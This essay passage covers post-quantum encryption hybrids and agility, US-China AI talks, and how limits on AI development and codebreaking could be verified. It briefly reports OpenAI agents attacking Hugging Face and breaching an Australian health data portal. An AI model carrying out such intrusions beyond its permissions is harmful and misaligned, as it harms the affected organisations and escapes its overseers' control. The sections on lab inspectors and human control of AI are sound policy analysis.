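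Many engineers therefore use hybrids. Vought describes how a browser and a server use one in TLS 1.3. The browser sends material for two key exchanges, one based on elliptic curves and one on ML-KEM. The server answers both, and the two machines combine the resulting shared secrets to derive the session's keys. An eavesdropper would have to break both exchanges to derive the same keys. With a hybrid signature, the receiver checks two signatures on the same file and rejects the file if either is invalid.

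If each algorithm had a 10 percent chance of failing in the next ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1 percent. But the failures may not be independent, because an AI that can defeat one algorithm may also be better than people at attacking the other. A large quantum computer would certainly break the elliptic-curve half, leaving only ML-KEM. Combining a lattice algorithm with one from a different post-quantum family would avoid the quantum problem. The Dutch government recommends using McEliece, FrodoKEM or ML-KEM in hybrids, though this advice predates the August attack on McEliece.

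Hybrids also protect against ordinary programming mistakes. The TROOPERS conference talk *Get in Loser* gives this as the main reason for using them, since ML-KEM software is new and elliptic-curve software has had years of testing. Vought is less enthusiastic, calling hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and leaving each agency to decide whether the extra complexity is worthwhile.

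If an algorithm fails anyway, cryptographic agility makes it faster to replace. If a programmer has written the algorithm into a hundred places in a program, someone has to find and rewrite every one. In an agile system, the program looks up the algorithm in a settings file, and an administrator can change it without waiting for a new version. If that reduced the ministry's next migration from eight years to one, a second break would expose only an eighth as much new traffic.

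The old algorithm also has to be removed. In 2015 attackers could trick browsers into using weak export encryption from the 1990s because nobody had removed it. Vought therefore wants agencies to be able to set their devices to accept only approved algorithms.

Replacing an algorithm also requires an alternative. For signatures, NIST has already standardised SLH-DSA, which relies on fingerprints instead of lattices but is slower and produces much larger signatures. For key exchange, NIST has chosen the code-based scheme HQC but hasn't finished the standard. Until it does, an American agency that lost confidence in ML-KEM would have no approved post-quantum replacement.

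Another fallback would be to deliver symmetric keys by hand, which armies can do more easily than banks. But under a November 2025 memo, Pentagon components have until the end of 2030 to phase out most of the shared-key systems they use for protection against quantum computers. The phase-out is understandable in normal times, because distributing and tracking secret keys for every device is slow and error-prone. It looks less wise after November's lattice result, because these systems would still work if every public-key algorithm failed. The Pentagon could keep some of them for its most important links.

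### What a country gains by finishing first

Suppose the United States finishes replacing its encryption in 2030 and China finishes in 2035. In 2032 a Chinese laboratory finds a fast way to solve the elliptic-curve problem. China has won the race to break encryption, but it can't use the method to read new American messages or forge American software updates. It can still read any American traffic it stored before 2030. Many Chinese banks and factories still depend on elliptic curves, and the United States could attack them if it stole the method or found it independently.

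In this example, the United States has made itself safer without being ahead in breaking encryption. It didn't need to guess who would find the break, or when, and it stays protected after a rival finds it. A country that finds the break first has an advantage only for the months or years until its rival finds it too, and its own systems stay vulnerable until it replaces their encryption.

Replacing encryption would not stop a Chinese hacker from breaking into an American laptop and reading messages after the laptop had decrypted them. Americans would also have to trust that the new algorithms were sound. Replacing their own encryption would not help them learn what Chinese leaders were planning, so a government that wants warning of an attack would still have a reason to look for its own way to break encryption.

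The example also assumes that the whole country finishes in 2030, but no American deadline requires that. Even if federal agencies met every date in Trump's order, China could still use its method against hospitals and power companies that kept their old equipment.

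## Whether the United States and China could limit the competition

A hospital that still relied on old encryption in 2032 would be safer if both governments had agreed not to attack hospitals, or if AI had developed slowly enough for the hospital to catch up. By early December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to spare hospitals or to slow AI development. They had promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to Bessent, to keep people involved in major military decisions.

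### What the two governments have agreed

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Bessent hoped the talks would stop powerful models from spreading to non-state groups, while China preferred technical discussions to political ones.

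At a summit in Washington that September, the two leaders set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical. Both promised another exchange, "by November 2026" in the White House's account and "in November 2026" in Beijing's. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese statement still called it AI.

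Such a channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident like the Hugging Face attack, but a government can only share incidents it knows about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests they share news of an AI cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks news of anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

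In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government could attack on purpose and report an accident. Even then, the victim would have somebody to question, which is better than guessing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans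 in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release.

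Talks between the two governments can easily lapse. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The Chinese government does not appear to have responded publicly to the American encryption warnings of 2 December. Its closest official statement came on 4 November, when the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning rejected British claims about Chinese hacking and called for new United Nations rules on cyber risks from AI (Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026)). Chinese officials may know no more about the undisclosed weakness than the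 public, or may prefer not to reveal what they know.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The two countries have tried to limit hacking before. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also promised to help with each other's cybercrime investigations and to set up a hotline for disputes about them.

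The agreement did not restrict ordinary spying. Earlier that year, the United States had discovered that hackers, probably working for China, had stolen the records of about 22 million people from the agency that manages federal employees. Another theft like that, or reading a foreign ministry's encrypted messages, would not have broken the agreement, because the purpose would have been intelligence and not commercial advantage.

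Commercial hacking fell, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that the break-ins it attributed to Chinese groups had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10.

American pressure may explain some of the decline in Chinese hacking. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on foreign hackers. Xi was also tightening his control of the armed forces and punishing corruption, which would have discouraged officers from stealing company secrets for extra money. Or the hackers may have become more selective and better at hiding, since FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. The timing suggests that the agreement caused only part of the decline, though the threat of sanctions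 may have both reduced the hacking and persuaded Xi to sign.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, by then back at the NSA, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the United States charged two men, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from companies around the world. The two countries were already in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to lose. Their current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

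Outsiders could tell roughly whether China was keeping the 2015 agreement because break-ins leave evidence on the victims' computers. If the two countries promised not to break each other's encryption, outsiders would have no similar evidence of whether they were keeping that promise.

### What an inspector could see

If the two governments agreed not to train any AI model more powerful than today's, an inspector would start by counting chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and they could hand over records of what they have produced and sold. The inspector would compare those records with the chips each laboratory had declared, then use satellite pictures and electricity records to look for hidden data centres. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, a training run on 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes.

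Some chips would be missing from the records. Jensen Huang, who recently resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, has admitted that some of the company's chips were smuggled, according to a headline in Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. China is also expanding its own chip industry. But a few thousand missing chips would matter little if a forbidden training run needed 100,000.

The inspector would then need to know what the declared chips were doing. If she examined a random 1 percent of the jobs on a laboratory's computers, she would be almost certain to see at least one job from a forbidden training run of 1,000 jobs. She would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing any from a codebreaking project that needed ten.

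Codebreaking could be such a small share of a laboratory's work that an inspector could miss it. The HAWK attack cost roughly $100,000, which a laboratory with a computing budget of $1 billion a year spends in less than an hour. The model behind that attack already existed, so a ban on training more powerful models would not have prevented it. An inspector who did notice such a job might not object, because a company has to attack a cipher to find out whether it is safe.

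Once found, a codebreaking method is only a document, so a government could show an inspector every one it admitted to having but could not prove that it had no others. The same is true of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Unlike counting missiles, showing an inspector a list of zero-days can make them useless, because the inspector can tell the makers, who will repair the flaws. A government could hide the details by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. It could then prove later that it had the file on that date, but it could still leave other files off the list.

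Using the method may leave no evidence either, since an agency can decrypt recorded communications on its own computers. By contrast, an attack that shuts down a hospital is obvious at once, although identifying the attacker may take months.

### Inspecting laboratories or sparing targets

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, propose that the United States and China place inspectors in each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read staff messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. They could also question employees and use AI to search the records for possible violations.

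The main aim of an agreement would be to stop AI from designing its own successors with little human involvement. Inspectors would first check whether the largest computing jobs were for research into making AI more capable. They could also limit how long AI agents worked by themselves, or check that a data centre was equipped only to run finished models.

In their AI Frontiers commentary, Choussat and Khoja argue that human inspectors can monitor a slowdown now. Many people think a slowdown is unworkable until engineers invent monitoring devices that protect trade secrets and that a government can't tamper with. Inspectors would learn companies' secrets, but Choussat and Khoja think foreign governments can steal those anyway. They point out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads by hand for more than two decades.

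The inspection proposal is persuasive for large training runs, which involve many people and machines, but it would be much harder to apply to codebreaking. A Chinese inspector who could read everything at an American company would learn about the undisclosed weakness that alarmed the NSA, along with any unrepaired software flaws. The company would therefore want to keep that work in a closed room, but then the inspector could not be sure that it was not using the room to break the agreement. Intelligence agencies could also do the codebreaking themselves, and neither country would let foreign inspectors into them.

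Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder limit, a cap on how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Checking compliance would not require reading a company's messages. The cap would slow the development of more powerful models, but it would not restrict how countries used their existing data centres.

The two countries could also accept that both will have powerful hacking tools and limit what they may attack. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at the United Nations that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The agreement was voluntary, and a ban on damage still lets each side prepare an attack and wait. American agencies later found that Chinese hackers had kept access to American infrastructure for at least five years. China denied responsibility,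 but it could also have argued that nobody had damaged anything.

A ban on entry would be stricter. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, proposed that nuclear powers agree to stay out of one another's nuclear command systems. Any intrusion would then be a violation, whether meant for spying or for damage. Each country could look for intruders in its own networks, without letting in foreign inspectors. If the United States obeyed the rule and China secretly broke it, the United States would lose its access to Chinese systems, but its nuclear forces would be no easier to attack than before.

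| Proposed limit | What somebody could check | How a country might cheat | Effect on codebreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on new data centres | Buildings, chips and electricity | Build a hidden site | Little, because existing models can already help |
| Inspectors in laboratories | Training runs, code and messages | Move work to a government agency | Some at companies, none at agencies |
| No damage to hospitals or banks | The damage, and sometimes who caused it | Plant access and wait, or blame somebody else | None on reading messages |
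| No entry to nuclear command systems | Intruders that defenders find | Hide better | None on reading intercepted messages |

The limits on targets would do most to prevent a disaster. They would also be easier for governments to accept, since an agency could agree to all of them and still collect most of its intelligence. But they would not stop a foreign government from reading a lawyer's or journalist's messages.

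### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not demand an immediate halt. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

Amodei went further in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The other two steps need competitors and governments to agree.

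In November, Alexandr Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are. The same month, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development.

Trump has refused to slow down. In September he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports two of Trump's reasons. Trump told Fox News that he would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

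Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their models were the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones. He also said, wrongly, that any AI-based attack came from the Chinese models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Australia said that one of them had also breached a government health data portal. His argument for staying ahead is more reasonable, because defenders with better AI can find and repair flaws sooner.

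The administration prefers voluntary commitments. According to Folha de Pernambuco, Trump signed an accord with six companies in September. It calls for them to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December, and to agree on minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. These measures may make American laboratories safer, but they do not limit how fast anyone advances, and they do not apply to Chinese companies.

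The effect of an American slowdown depends heavily on whether China slows down too. Suppose the United States is four months ahead and halves its speed. If China keeps its speed, it catches up in eight months. If China also halves its speed, it needs eight months to reach the present American level, so the American lead, measured in time, doubles. The administration is right that the United States could lose its lead by slowing down alone, but that is not a reason to refuse a joint slowdown that it could verify.

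China has not offered to limit the competition. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security described six main risks from AI, including a threat to China's political system. AI's growing ability to hack has worried officials in Beijing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. Programmers in California recently said they had used AI to build a program that could easily have taken over millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most important app.

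A country that is behind may see a slowdown as a way to keep it behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. A Chinese official could easily conclude that Washington was more interested in slowing China's progress than in slowing its own.

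Even a joint slowdown would help encryption only modestly. If it delayed the next generation of models by two years, an organisation that needed eight years to replace its encryption could do another quarter of the work. Existing models could still search for attacks during the delay.

The American government may have tried a narrower limit. IRIB News' *هشدار NSA به اوپنایآی و آنتروپیک درباره تحقیقات رمزنگاری با هوش مصنوعی*, a report by Iran's state broadcaster, cites reports in The New York Times and the Financial Times that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their codebreaking research or confine it to small, supervised groups. If this second-hand account is right, the request would reduce the risk that a company's discovery leaks. But the NSA has its own codebreakers, so Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that it wanted to keep such research to itself.

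### Cooperation that needs little trust

Some forms of cooperation would be worthwhile even if neither side trusted the other. An analyst named Teng, quoted by China Daily, suggests that the two countries work together to counter AI-enabled cybercrime and attacks by non-state groups, test the safety of models, and protect critical infrastructure. He calls this "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession.

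The two countries could also test ciphers together in public. Cryptographers already do some of this. A Chinese team entered a lattice scheme called LAC in NIST's post-quantum competition, and researchers abroad can attack the proposals in China's own competition. The governments could choose a set of targets, including ML-KEM and the leading Chinese candidates, and invite laboratories in both countries to attack them with their best models. The laboratories would report how much effort they spent on each target, as the review group CIRG wants.

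Anyone could check a key recovered from a small version of a cipher, as with HAWK-256. Every attack that researchers published would help both countries choose safer ciphers. A government could still keep its best attack secret, as it can now, but public testing would make it more likely that somebody else discovered it.

Each government could promise to tell software makers about some of the flaws it finds in products that both countries use, starting with software that runs hospitals or power stations. Each could check that the flaws the other reported were real, but not that the other had reported every flaw it found.

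China's rules make this harder. Alibaba got into trouble with regulators over the Log4j flaw after one of its engineers told the American foundation that maintains the software, which then repaired it for everyone. The two governments could agree not to penalise anyone for telling a product's maker first, but neither could be sure that the other's hackers would not exploit the flaw while the maker repaired it.
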